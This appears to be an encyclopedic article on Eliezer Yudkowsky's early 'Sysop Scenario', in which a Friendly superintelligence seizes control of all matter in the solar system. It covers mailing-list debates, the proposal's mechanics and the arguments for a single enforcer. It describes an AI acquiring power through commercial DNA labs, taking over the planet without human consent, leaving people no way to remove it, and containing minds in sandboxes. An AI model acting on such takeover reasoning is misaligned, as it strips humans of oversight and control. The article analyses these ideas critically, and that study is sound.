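# The Sysop Scenario in Early Friendly AI Writing

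## What the Sysop scenario was and where it was discussed

The Sysop Scenario is a future that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, described and defended in 2000 and 2001. In it, the first superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, turns out to be benevolent and becomes the operating system for all the matter in the solar system, and later for all of human space. It stops anyone from killing, harming or altering another person without permission, and otherwise leaves people to do what they like. Yudkowsky called this superintelligence a Sysop, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) also describes it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". "Friendly AI" was his term for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, however powerful it becomes.

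"Sysop" is short for "system operator", the title of the person who ran a bulletin board or an online forum. *The Rise and Fall of Sysopdom* (Zittrain, 1997) describes the job on CompuServe, a commercial online service. A sysop there could erase a message, retitle it or move it somewhere less visible, and could lock a subscriber out of the forum. Some published rules and issued formal warnings, while others left the forum unattended for months. Most earned little or nothing for the work. By 1997 the word was already going out of use (Zittrain called it "a dusty anachronism"), so the jargon Yudkowsky borrowed was slightly old, but it clearly meant someone with nearly absolute power over a small place who for the most part leaves you alone. In Zittrain's account, this power was tolerable partly because annoyed members could go to another forum. People living under a Sysop that runs all the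 matter within reach would not have that option.

### The lists and the people on them

The argument took place mostly on two mailing lists. The older was the Extropians list, which Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) calls the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. The article's writer is a transhumanist himself, so this is an insider's view. Yudkowsky was among the list's best-known contributors in those years, along with Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg.

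Many of these readers were libertarians, so a proposal to put one power over everybody was bound to meet resistance. In March 2000 a contributor called den Otter asked how the list would react if a government fitted everyone with a chip that corrected harmful behaviour. He guessed that most members "wouldn't be too happy about it". Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, agreed that such a system would be unacceptable in human hands. He argued that the "antigovernmental heuristics of transhumanism" came from the historical fact that government doesn't work, and denied that the lesson applied to an AI.

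The second list was SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how startling an idea about the future is. The list was running by 2 April 2000, when Greg A (2000) posted there about an article in the *Washington Post*.

In March of that year, Yudkowsky signed his emails as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. By September he was signing as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a new non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Singularity" here means the point at which technology first produces greater-than-human intelligence. The institute published both of the long papers relevant to the Sysop scenario, the first in 2001 and its successor in 2004.

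Brian Atkins, who had founded the institute with Yudkowsky, also argued for the Sysop on the lists. Den Otter, Sandberg, Jim Fehlinger and Jeff Bone raised various doubts. Some readers got tired of the subject. In September 2000 one of them complained of "redundant descriptions of how wonderful the sysop will be" and asked to see some results. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* that he was getting sick of the man's attitude.

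According to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a summary of one attendee's recollections, Yudkowsky proposed a Sysop to five people in his first public talk, at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001. They were amused and critical, and objected that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The attendee was recalling the talk more than twenty years later, but the reaction fits what is preserved in the list archives.

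These documents are more optimistic than Yudkowsky's recent work. In 2001 he thought Friendly AI was a hard but solvable problem, and he wanted to work on it without delay. He now holds that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die, and Mindplex reports that he regards Friendly AI as a failed project.

### Why one machine might end up in control

The idea that a single computer program could come to run the solar system rested on a few technical expectations that Yudkowsky held and that much of his audience on these lists took seriously.

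Yudkowsky began with the seed AI, an AI built to improve its own design repeatedly. Each improvement would make it a somewhat better programmer, so the next would come sooner or go deeper. He expected this process to accelerate into a hard takeoff, by which he meant a rise from roughly human ability (or less) to superintelligence in days or hours. He expected this partly because a neuron fires about 200 times a second, while the kind of processor he had in mind runs two billion cycles in that time. He also thought that delay would make the takeoff more abrupt. In his view, it would start once the AI had enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting itself, so the longer researchers took to build a working AI, the more hardware it would have available.

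A superintelligence would act on the physical world through molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build arbitrary objects to atomic specification. The engineer Eric Drexler had made the idea famous with *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and Yudkowsky relied on the lower limits Drexler worked out in *Nanosystems* in 1992 for what the technology could do. A one-kilogram mechanical nanocomputer would hold 10¹² processors, each performing 10⁹ operations a second, for a total of 10²¹. Yudkowsky put the human brain at around 10¹⁷, so the nanocomputer would be ten thousand times faster. Drexler's design also included manufacturing systems that copy themselves in less than an hour. At one doubling an hour, a single device becomes more than sixteen million in a day. Because of this growth rate, a replicator loose in the environment could reduce the living world to dust within days. Yudkowsky therefore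 called nanotechnology "the 'deadline' for AI" and wanted a trustworthy superintelligence in place before anyone had nanotechnological weapons.

Yudkowsky used an example from biology to show how a computer program could obtain such machinery. An AI able to work out how proteins fold could design useful ones, order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory, have another turn the DNA into protein, and build up from there. The wait would be the laboratories' turnaround time. This step is very important to the scenario, and the example only sketches it. Yudkowsky did not think his case depended on it, though, because he considered an intelligence above the human level to be enormously powerful with or without special equipment.

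Under these expectations, the first AI to take off would reach superintelligence before any competing project could catch up, and would then acquire a technology nobody else had. It would hold, "at least in potential, nearly absolute physical power over our world". In Yudkowsky's view, this would happen whether or not anyone wanted it, because the power follows from the speed of self-improvement. By 2001 he was calling the first successful Friendly AI above the human level the Transition Guide. It would decide how to use its power, and might choose to become a Sysop.

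Yudkowsky gave two reasons for assuming a hard takeoff. He thought it the most likely course of events, and he also thought assuming it was cautious engineering. Just as a bridge designer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks, the designer of a Friendly AI should assume that it will become extremely powerful very fast. The second reason is a good reason to build the AI carefully even if a hard takeoff is improbable, but it is not evidence that a hard takeoff will happen, and the Sysop Scenario depends on one. If takeoff lasts years, AIs develop within the existing economy and balance of power, they have to cooperate with people and with each other, and none of them could become the operating system for everyone. Yudkowsky also considered a slow takeoff, in which he gave Friendly AIs the more modest role of honest advisers and researchers.

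An upload is a human mind running on a computer. The method usually imagined was the "Moravec transfer", in which a microscopic robot enters the brain, studies one neuron until it can predict the neuron's outputs, and takes over its job. This is repeated for every neuron until the whole mind runs on artificial hardware, without the person ever losing consciousness. Yudkowsky supposed that everyone would be offered uploading and that some would decline. For those who accepted, the comparison to an operating system would be almost literal, because an upload lives in a computer's memory, and nothing can access a region of that memory unless the underlying system allows it.

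### The polises of *Diaspora*

Yudkowsky referred his readers to Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Diaspora* for a concrete picture of such a life. Most humans in the book are uploads, called citizens, who live in communities called polises. A polis is a computer a few metres across, by Yudkowsky's guess, with trillions of inhabitants or more, and it runs on its own hardware under its own rules. The polises form a loose coalition. A few robots roam the solar system, and the last biological humans, called "fleshers", remain on Earth, some of them genetically modified.

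Yudkowsky quoted at length a passage from the novel about the moment a newly made mind becomes aware of itself, and wrote that it had "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity". From then on the mind is a citizen, and nobody can intervene in it without its consent. Egan builds this principle into the deepest level of the polis, so nobody can break it the way they could break a law. This also means that nobody can help a citizen who goes mad and is too damaged to ask for help, or even to choose death. Such a citizen may suffer for tens of thousands of years of subjective time.

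Yudkowsky then reprinted the passage with his own questions inserted. He asked how the polis defines self-awareness, how it defines consent, and whether the citizen could have authorised help in advance. Nobody could program the rule without answering the first two questions, but he left them as matters of "fine detail". He drew the general lesson that most questions about what is good should be handed back to the individual. If someone wants to live, nobody may interfere, and probably the same holds for someone who wants to die. He called this volition-based Friendliness. In the writing of 2000 and 2001, "volition" means what a person wills for himself or herself.

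Yudkowsky thought most of Egan's *Diaspora* was wrong as a forecast. He found the characters too human, and none of them are superintelligences. His more serious objection was that Egan never explains why all the polises have become peaceful. Each polis has sole control of its own hardware, and nothing above or beneath them enforces peace. The Sysop Scenario puts a single operating system under all of them. Communities with different customs could still exist on top of it, as what Yudkowsky called "Sysop skins", although he doubted that the real future would look so familiar.

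### A timeline of the documents

Most of the record consists of emails written quickly in reply to someone. Two of the disputes listed here arose in threads that started as discussions of whether we live in a computer simulation. *Creating Friendly AI* is a paper of nearly book length, but it covers the scenario in a short "interlude" and calls the whole discussion a side issue.

- 13 March 2000, Extropians list. Yudkowsky replies point by point to den Otter on whether a person who wants to survive should try to upload himself first or help to build a "Sysop Mind".
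- September 2000, Extropians list. The exchange with the weary reader takes place, in a thread about something called Earthweb.
- 15 March 2001, Extropians list. In the thread "Sysop vs. Liberty", Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, takes up a standing challenge from Yudkowsky to name one concrete thing that a Sysop would stop people from doing.
- 15 June 2001. The Singularity Institute releases version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky had put an early draft online in January, and a version for open comment had been going round among transhumanists since 18 April.
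- 3 August 2001, Extropians list. In the thread "Sysops and enlightened despots", Atkins asks what stable state there could be other than a Sysop or total death. Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, replies, and about seven hours later Atkins (2001), in the same thread, answers him.
- 7 December 2001, SL4. Bone (2001), in *Re: Sysop yet again*, writes to Atkins about earthquakes, bad weather and the other accidents that would go on killing people after the end of disease and old age.
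- December 2001, Extropians list. Yudkowsky, in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, calls the Sysop a prediction and leaves it to the first Friendly superintelligence to decide whether one is needed.
- May 2004. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, sets out a new account of what a Friendly AI should do, which starts from what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

The last of these first appeared on the SL4 Wiki under the title "Collective Volition". In the announcement the Foresight Institute carried in June 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species was okay with it.

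## How the Sysop was supposed to work

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used a working model called volition-based Friendliness. On the negative side, the AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to do something about them when it sees them happening. On the positive side, it should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. The word "involuntary" matters because Yudkowsky thought that death might be wrong only insofar as somebody doesn't want to die. He raised the case of a doctor who gives a terminally ill patient a lethal injection at the patient's explicit and informed request, which is not unfriendly by this standard.

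If a request would hurt someone else, avoiding harm takes priority, because a Friendly AI does what you ask only "as long as it doesn't hurt anyone else". Yudkowsky also summarized Friendliness more briefly as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he worded this for humans and did not expect a young AI to understand it. He wanted programmers to build an AI that wants to learn what Friendliness is and is able to, rather than write a list of prohibitions into it.

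The Sysop's main rule prohibited killing, harming or altering people without their permission. Yudkowsky placed the Sysop somewhere between a "friendly local wish-granting genie" and a law of physics. It would do whatever the inhabitants asked, even make them superintelligent, but it would make intruding into someone else's living space as impossible as violating the conservation of momentum. His examples of requests it would refuse are killing another person, uploading and upgrading someone against their will, and using more than your share of the solar system's resources. Taking more than your share need not injure anyone's body or mind, so the Sysop would also need a system of property.

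### From the first Friendly AI to the Sysop

The Transition Guide first has to decide whether to take the power within its reach. Yudkowsky thought it should, and that events would then go roughly as follows.

1. The Transition Guide develops nanotechnology by whatever route takes the least physical time.
2. It turns itself into a Sysop, or builds one.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with "nanobots, femtobots, Planckbots", or whatever kind of machine turns out to be the limit of technology.
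4. It offers every living person a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the solar system, and staying on Earth. People may also stay for a while to think about it.

A femtobot would be about the size of an atomic nucleus, and a Planckbot would be some twenty orders of magnitude smaller. Yudkowsky was admitting that he did not know how small such machines could be. The share is a six-billionth because about six billion people were alive in 2001. If the Sun is divided up too, each person would get about 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, roughly a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. The offer would not depend on present wealth. Some people worried that only the rich could afford the Singularity, and Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligent Friendly AI with nanotechnology "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own". *Diaspora* calls the corresponding mass migration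 into computers the Introdus, and Yudkowsky liked to picture the Singularity sending out an "Introdus wavefront".

Yudkowsky did not include a step in which humanity agrees to have a Sysop. The Sysop's machines have already covered the planet by the time it offers people the choice of uploading. The rule about consent governs what happens to each person's body, mind and property once the Sysop is in place.

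### Commands and errors

An application programming interface (API) is the set of commands one program can use to request actions from another. A word processor, for example, saves a file by sending a request to the operating system rather than writing to the disk directly, and the operating system may reject the request if the file belongs to another user. Yudkowsky imagined people controlling matter in the same way. In an email to the Extropians list, he wrote that "you own and control your own computronium", meaning matter rebuilt into the most efficient possible computer. The owner would exercise that control through the Sysop's API, which would return an error for any attempt to violate another citizen's rights.

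The Sysop could work with solid objects only if its machinery was inside them. Yudkowsky wrote that all the matter in the solar system would be "SysopMatter", and that nobody would notice unless they wanted to or tried to "zap someone without their consent". A starship would offer no escape, because its builders would have to make it from SysopMatter. At the next star they would build with SysopMatter tools, which would produce more SysopMatter.

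Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, in a footnote to *Creating Friendly AI*, imagines someone who strongly dislikes the appearance of interference. For that person, the Sysop's interface might become transparent. He could reshape his own matter however he liked, and would first notice the Sysop when he asked for a laser pointed at someone else's home and got an "illegal operation" error. Readers in 2001 knew the phrase from Windows, which displayed it when it shut down a program that had, for example, tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use.

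Yudkowsky gave only the command and the error, but the steps between them are easy to fill in. Suppose the man owns a few tonnes of rock and tells it to become a cutting laser. The rock is SysopMatter, so the instruction goes to the Sysop, which checks it against the rule. The rock is his, and a laser for carving his own statues affects nobody else, so the Sysop reshapes the rock. Then he tells the laser to fire at the house next door. The Sysop works out that the beam would burn through someone else's house, finds that the owner has not given permission, and does not carry out the command. If the neighbour had asked for the house to be demolished, the Sysop would have carried out the same command.

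In the footnote, the error comes slightly earlier, when the man tries to make a laser that is already aimed. This makes little difference, because a finished laser would still be SysopMatter and the Sysop could refuse the next command just as easily. For the same reason, the Sysop would not need to ban lasers or most other things that governments restrict as dangerous. It could let people own them and block only harmful uses.

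Police and courts mostly act after the harm, when they identify the offender, prove guilt and impose a punishment, hoping to deter others. Locks, patrols and gun laws prevent some crimes, but a determined person can often get round them. A Sysop prevents the attack itself, so there is no victim and no reason to punish the man with the laser, who just gets an error and can go back to his statues.

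The Sysop has to decide whether to allow an act before it happens, by predicting what the act would do, whereas a court has months afterwards to establish what happened and whether there was an excuse. The scheme therefore depends on the Sysop's judgement. When a list member called Emlyn objected that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid, Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how far you expected it to "make these decisions correctly".

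The rule also protects people inside somebody else's property. Justin Corwin, another member of the list, described a game theory experiment in which he would simulate minds of about human intelligence on his own hardware. Most of them would get hurt, and at the end he would take back the mass they ran on, which would kill them. He asked whether the Sysop would return an error, and Yudkowsky said in effect that it would. Corwin would not be allowed to run the simulation in enough detail to create actual citizens, and would have to study his question at a higher level of abstraction. A few days later Yudkowsky wrote more generally that making a mind gives the maker no right to command it, and that the new mind is an independent citizen from the moment it exists.

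Ownership under a Sysop is the right to give commands that the Sysop will normally carry out, but the Sysop always makes the final decision. Worley (2001) understood this correctly in *Sysop vs. Liberty* when he complained that the Sysop would tell him what he couldn't do with computronium built by his own nanobots.

The comparison with an operating system fits uploads very well and people who stay on Earth much less well. Yudkowsky thought that unmodified biology could probably be left "safely Sysop-free". But a punch from an ordinary human body doesn't go through an API, so the Sysop could not stop it by returning an error. Machines in the air or in the victim's clothes could presumably stop it, though that would be physical restraint, and the person throwing the punch would certainly notice.

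### Sysop skins and the people who stay on Earth

Yudkowsky allowed for "Sysop skins", virtual operating systems that would run on top of the Sysop, each serving one community. In the software of the time, a skin changed the buttons and colours of a program such as a music player, but not how it worked. A Sysop skin would go deeper and could set the laws and customs of a place, and perhaps its apparent physics.

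A community's skin could add rules for people who accepted them, such as a ban on music or a required vote before anyone put up a building, but it could not remove the base layer's protections against harm. If somebody tried to write a virtual operating system that let its owner create and abuse another sentient being, "the underlying operating system will step in". Present-day virtual machines work in much the same way. A computer can run several guest operating systems at once, each managing its own programs, but the host controls which parts of the real hardware they can reach.

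Some people would refuse to upload. Yudkowsky called them pedestrians, a word he credited to the pseudonymous "Debbie the Roboteer". A pedestrian chooses to stay within human limits and twentieth-century technology when other options are available. He wrote that pedestrians are slow and get rained on but still have rights, and "you can't just run them over". He thought Earth might become a reserve for them if enough people wanted one.

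His test for whether this would be fair is proportional. If the fraction of humanity that stays behind is at least as large as Earth's fraction of the solar system's mass, it seems fair to let them have the planet. Earth makes up about three millionths of that mass, so about 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough. If the Sun is excluded, Earth is about 0.2 per cent of what remains, and the number rises to about thirteen million.

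Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep a presence on Earth, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes". It would make sure nobody there set up a community for torturing its inhabitants, tried to absorb the other people on the planet, or even created "a tormentable AI on their home computer". To prevent the last of these, the Sysop would have to know what every home computer was running. So "unobtrusive" can only mean that people would not notice the Sysop. It would still watch them very closely, including those who had stayed behind to get away from this sort of technology.

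### Shares and the right to copy oneself

An upload can copy itself as easily as any other file, which causes trouble for a system of equal shares. Suppose the Sysop divided the solar system again each time a new person appeared, and one man began copying himself. After 33 doublings he would number more than eight billion and hold nearly three-fifths of everything, and everyone else's share would have fallen to about two-fifths of what it was. If others copied themselves to keep up, all the shares would shrink towards nothing. Yudkowsky traced the problem to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and described it as humanity "cloning itself into abject poverty three subjective seconds after the Singularity".

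In Yudkowsky's solution, the Sysop divides the available mass once, among the people alive at the time of the Singularity, and keeps track of who owns what from then on. It also sets a Minimum Living Space, an amount of matter, energy and computing power that every new citizen must receive from whoever creates them. He suggested that this might be enough to think at full speed as a transhuman and keep forming new memories until the universe collapses, or until mining probes return from Alpha Centauri with more. Someone without a Minimum Living Space to spare therefore cannot create a new citizen, as he wrote in a March 2001 email.

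Suppose a woman owns 1,000 units of property and each citizen must have at least 10 (these numbers are not Yudkowsky's). Her property can support 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 people, including her, so she can create at most 99 new citizens. If she creates all 99, each of the 100 has 10 units and none can create anyone else. She could instead create fewer citizens, give them more, and let them create others, but the total still could not exceed 100. Every new citizen's minimum comes out of her original 1,000 units, so nobody else's share shrinks.

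In practice, people would start with far more room than this. Yudkowsky estimated that the solar system contained billions, possibly quadrillions, of Minimum Living Spaces for each person alive, and suggested that one might serve as a unit of currency worth about a dollar. Someone who kept copying themselves would still reach the limit after about thirty doublings if they started with a billion spaces, or about fifty if they started with a quadrillion. A mind that could copy itself in a second would get there within a minute, so the limit is needed even in a very rich world.

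The questions in that email came from Robert Bradbury, who asked whether copies would have the right to copy themselves. Yudkowsky replied that they would if they had the resources, but that creating a creature with an urge to reproduce and giving it only a single Minimum Living Space would probably count as child abuse. He suggested giving it ten, then a thousand, and then at least a thousandth of the creator's own property. In the example above, the woman could create at most nine copies with ten Minimum Living Spaces (100 units) each, and none with a thousand (10,000 units).

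Copies would also be free to give up what they had. Lee Corbin, another contributor, had apparently said he would not mind being one of several versions of himself. Yudkowsky supposed that Corbin could make a second self with full citizenship, and the less efficient of the two could then choose to die and leave his resources to the other. This would be acceptable because the one choosing to die wouldn't care, but it might be illegal to build a compulsion to do so into the copy.

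Yudkowsky was willing to drop these rules if computing power turned out to be so plentiful that even the fastest self-copier could not exhaust it. *Creating Friendly AI* introduced them only to show that reproduction into poverty was a solvable problem.

### What Yudkowsky left open and what he decided

The Sysop is neutral on many questions about how to live, such as whether a long life is better than a short one, whether people should upload, and what they should build with their share. It helps anyone who wants to become a superintelligence and lets anyone who prefers it farm a field on Earth by hand. Yudkowsky said that handing such questions back to individuals "enormously simplifies a lot of moral issues", which is true of most issues that concern only one person.

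Giving each living person an equal share reflects a particular view of justice. It overrides every existing claim to anything beyond Earth, as well as any weight people might want to give to need, merit or prior use. After the first division, the Sysop applies a different view and protects whatever holdings result, however unequal they become. The cut-off date also matters, because a baby born the day before it gets a six-billionth of the solar system, while one born the day after gets what its parents can spare, with the Minimum Living Space as a floor. A couple with five children has seven shares, but a couple who had planned to start a family the next year has two and must provide for their children out of them.

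Yudkowsky also held that citizenship belongs to minds, including simulated ones, whether or not they have human bodies and whatever their creators wanted. This generous rule requires the Sysop to tell which of the processes running on people's computers are persons, and the paper gives no test for this. The remark about child abuse also goes beyond consent. A copy created with a small allowance did not exist before, so nothing was taken from it against its will. Yudkowsky must therefore have been relying on some idea of what a decent start in life requires.

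Yudkowsky would have denied that these decisions were his to make. He began his answer to Bradbury by reminding him that he was not a Sysop, and that "being a Friendly AI programmer doesn't mean that you get to make the rules". The shares and allowances were guesses about what a Friendly superintelligence would decide. *Creating Friendly AI* described even fulfilling requests and relieving involuntary pain as "interim results", which rested on something more basic in how humans arrive at their moral views. This is a fair answer to objections about a particular number, but it also means that nobody could rely on the equal share as a promise.

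The design gives the inhabitants no binding vote on whether the Sysop continues to exist, and no other way to remove it. Fehlinger asked whether they could unanimously decide to leave together and "ditch the Sysop entity". Yudkowsky replied that a Sysop is a Friendly superintelligence that has concluded that this arrangement serves Friendliness best. He added that if some catastrophe showed otherwise, the superintelligence would stop being a Sysop and people could leave without it, though torture and child abuse might then return to the universe. The inhabitants' wishes would presumably carry weight in the superintelligence's decision about whether to remain a Sysop.

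Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the imagery too seriously. He called several parts of his own scenario "anthropomorphic", his word for thinking that wrongly gives minds in general the features of human ones. He wrote that the man with the laser and his error message were "incredibly anthropomorphic" and sounded like "a child's fantasy, which signals failure of imagination". He kept the example because it showed that a being could be all-powerful without being meddlesome. He also called the reserve on Earth and the Sysop skins anthropomorphic. He added that all of it might be as badly wrong as the best guesses anyone could have made a million years ago. He concluded that the Transition Guide would have to be able to work out the right arrangement itself.

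## The case for a single enforcer

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky called the choice between a Sysop and many independent communities "subgoal content", meaning that it should depend entirely on the consequences of each. He expected a Friendly AI to choose the Sysop because he saw two serious problems with the alternative. If someone showed that neither problem was real, or that a Sysop wouldn't help with them, he would no longer have a reason to expect one. In emails from the year before, he had also argued that even a selfish person should want a Sysop, and want it soon.

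### Repeated draws

Without a Sysop, each new seed AI could become the operating system of its own polis, like the separate communities in *Diaspora*, and people could live under whichever version of Friendliness they preferred. Yudkowsky doubted that this would last, because a long enough series of new AIs would eventually include a dangerous one. If you keep flipping through a deck of cards, he wrote, "sooner or later you'll turn up the ace of spades". In his example, most of the new AIs are good and an occasional "evil solipsist AI" keeps to itself, but then an "evil aggressor AI" arrives and consumes everyone in the solar system whom an existing superintelligence isn't already protecting.

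He gave no numbers, but the odds are easy to calculate. If each new superintelligence has a chance p of being an aggressor, the chance that none of the first n is an aggressor is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, an aggressor is more likely than not by the 69th superintelligence, and the chance of having none is about 37% after 100 and 0.7% after 500. Making each AI ten times safer mostly delays the first aggressor. If p is 0.1%, the chance of having none is still 61% after 500, but it falls below 1% after 5,000.

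The conclusion that everyone eventually loses needs five premises:

1. People go on creating superintelligences indefinitely.
2. The chance that a new one is an aggressor does not fall quickly towards zero.
3. The draws are independent.
4. Offence beats defence, so an aggressor can destroy its targets.
5. The existing superintelligences cannot stop it by acting together.

The second premise matters because if the risk started at 1% and halved with each new AI, the chance of never meeting an aggressor would be about 98%, however many AIs people built. The third matters because if every AI used the same design, they might all be good or all be bad, and building a hundred would be little riskier than building one.

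Brian Atkins defended the last two premises on the Extropians list in August 2001. He wrote that "All it takes is one Blight to wipe us out", borrowing the name of a malevolent superintelligence from a Vernor Vinge novel. He thought the danger would grow as people became more than human. In another message that month, he argued that the only full protection is to be as smart as the smartest individual, who can otherwise invent something you have no defence against. By his account, everyone would have to stay at the same level of intelligence and technology permanently, and even then a group might gang up on one person.

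Sandberg disputed the premise that certain technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating, and expected countermeasures to emerge along with the disasters. Arriving earlier also helps the defenders, because by the time the hundredth superintelligence appears, the other ninety-nine have had longer to improve themselves and already own most of the matter. Atkins replied that having survived the nuclear age so far didn't guarantee survival once six billion individuals had far greater powers. That is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that a newcomer would defeat the established superintelligences.

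A Sysop would let people create bad minds but make those minds run on matter it controls, where an attack produces only an error. This works only if the Sysop can contain a mind that is trying to get out. Yudkowsky expected it to use something like a perfected version of Java, the programming language whose "sandbox" was supposed to keep a downloaded program away from the rest of the computer. People broke out of Java's sandbox because its human designers had made mistakes. He believed that a superintelligence could avoid such mistakes, and that even a small one could design a container that a larger one couldn't escape.

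### The hell polis

In March 2000, Yudkowsky thought it extraordinarily unlikely that defence would have an absolute advantage over offence at the limits of technology. By 2001 he was less sure. He observed that offence had pulled well ahead in the twentieth century, and that no shield could survive a direct hit from a nuclear weapon, but of the ultimate technology he said only that "It could go either way."

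If defence is stronger than offence, people don't have to fear the aggressor, but outsiders also can't get into a badly run polis. Yudkowsky thought this was worse. He imagined a polis whose ruling class creates and tortures "countless trillions" of minds that never chose to live there and cannot leave. Everyone else may know about it but never be able to break through the polis's defences to stop it.

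This argument assumes that minds running on computers can suffer, that at least one of a great many polises would have cruel rulers, and that preventing the cruelty is worth the loss of independence for everyone else. Yudkowsky acknowledged the last assumption. One of the claims he listed as counting against a Sysop, if true, was that the frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh that of people in hell polises. That claim is hard to believe if the victims number in the trillions, since most people living under a Sysop would hardly notice it.

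### Offence, defence and the cases between them

According to these two arguments, an aggressor eventually destroys everyone if offence is stronger than defence, and hell polises are permanent if defence is stronger. Yudkowsky concluded that in either case, one operating system should underlie all the communities.

In the second case the Sysop has to come first. If a hell polis has put up unbreakable walls, a Sysop built afterwards can't get through them. The argument therefore supports a Sysop only if the first superintelligence takes control of all the matter before anyone else can fortify some of it.

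Between the two extremes, an attack might succeed but leave the victim enough time to destroy the attacker in return. Most superintelligences would then hold back, although if enough were created, one might eventually be willing to die. A hell polis could protect itself with the same threat of retaliation. Both of Yudkowsky's problems would remain, in a milder form.

The dilemma fails if a large coalition can overpower any single superintelligence. Such a coalition could defeat the aggressor and break into the hell polis, provided it knew what was happening inside. In December 2001, during a discussion of a constitution shared by otherwise independent communities, Yudkowsky asked Sandberg how anyone would detect a community that created and enslaved sentient beings entirely inside its own walls. A coalition would need to inspect everybody's computers to be sure, but that doesn't show that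 a single mind must do the inspecting.

### The peace treaty

The argument addressed to selfish people came up in March 2000, when Yudkowsky reopened an old dispute with den Otter in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000). Den Otter wanted above all to survive the Singularity, and a year earlier he had written that a rational person would delay it "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself".

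Den Otter wanted to upload himself first. Under his plan, a group would test uploading on rodents, dogs and monkeys, and then have a "dumb" computer upload all its members. Each member might then be shot into space in a self-sufficient capsule, or they might share one machine and fight or merge inside it. He thought building a superhuman AI instead was Russian roulette, and made sense only in an emergency, such as runaway nanomachines already eating the planet. In that kind of emergency he would accept a Sysop, but only a temporary one.

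Yudkowsky took den Otter's selfish aim as given and argued that the plan would lead back to a Sysop. He imagined a thousand people uploading themselves and becoming "Powers", the lists' word for superintelligent beings.

1. If offence beats defence, the thousand will fight until one is left. None of them has any special advantage, so each has a 0.1% chance of being the survivor.
2. They cannot rely on promises, because no human or former human is transparent enough to trust. A human judge would have the same defect.
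3. A thousandth of the solar system is nearly as good to its owner as the whole of it, since nobody's life becomes a thousand times more enjoyable when their share of matter grows that much.
4. They should therefore create a neutral enforcer that prevents them from harming each other and divides the resources equally.
5. That enforcer is a Sysop. If they would have to build one anyway, they gain nothing by uploading themselves first.

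Den Otter helped make the case for the second premise. Yudkowsky had said that den Otter's group planned to upload themselves and then erase the rest of humanity. Den Otter answered that this was "optional", and that if it were the most logical course, every ascending mind would do it. Anyone uploading alongside him would have had good reason to want a treaty. When another list member, sayke, asked whether he could be the treaty, Yudkowsky refused: "I don't trust you. I can't see your source code".

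The third premise can be much weaker than Yudkowsky made it. If the whole solar system is worth 1 to its owner and a thousandth of it is worth v, then fighting for everything, with a 0.001 chance of winning, is worth 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. At this stage Yudkowsky gave a Sysop a 30% chance of working, so it is worth 0.3 × v. The Sysop is the better choice whenever v is more than about 0.0033, or a third of one per cent of the value of the whole. The argument fails only for someone who values matter almost exactly in proportion to its quantity.

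Yudkowsky later compared the two gambles by how many particles each might provide, assuming the Sysop would divide the solar system among all humanity. He gave the Sysop a 10% to 70% chance of providing 10⁴⁷ particles, and gave uploading between one chance in a billion and one in a thousand of providing 10⁵⁶. On average, uploading yields at least 10⁴⁷ particles and the Sysop at most 7 × 10⁴⁶, so the comparison supports a Sysop only if more matter brings sharply diminishing returns. Yudkowsky had already tested that assumption by asking den Otter whether he'd prefer a certain six-billionth of the solar system or one chance in six billion of getting all of it. Den Otter chose the certain share, but objected that his real rivals would be a small elite.

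Den Otter cared less about the quantity of matter than about staying alive. He thought the uploads could survive through mutually assured destruction, in which nobody attacks because the victim would strike back. He argued that if this had worked for "tribes of highly irrational monkeys", it should work for rational superintelligences. He put the uploads' chances in the same 10% to 70% range as the Sysop's, and said he would rather fight a thousand equals than one vastly superior mind.

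Yudkowsky gave 20% to 40% as the chance that physics would permit a stable stand-off, but he didn't believe the uploads could reach one. They would all have to improve themselves at the same rate, from a basement laboratory up to superintelligence, without anyone getting far enough ahead to strike first. He thought one of them would pull ahead, see the "crushing necessity" of writing a Sysop before anyone else did, and end up as the only Power.

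This makes the treaty harder to explain. An upload who is far ahead of the other 999 has no need to bargain with them and could write a Sysop that serves only himself. The thousand would have to agree before uploading, while they are still roughly equal and nobody knows who will get ahead. Yudkowsky framed it this way when he told den Otter that his present judgement mattered, not what he would think as a superintelligence. But an agreement among humans binds the eventual winner only if the neutral enforcer is running before he wins. This supports Yudkowsky's advice to build the Sysop first, but not his prediction that rival uploads would build a neutral one by themselves.

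He also dismissed the idea that the Powers might cooperate through what Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality", in which each cooperates because it knows the others reason as it does. Yudkowsky now expects that superintelligences could make reliable agreements with one another, but that those agreements would leave humans out. If they can, the uploads would have less need for a separate enforcer, but people who had not uploaded would be no safer.

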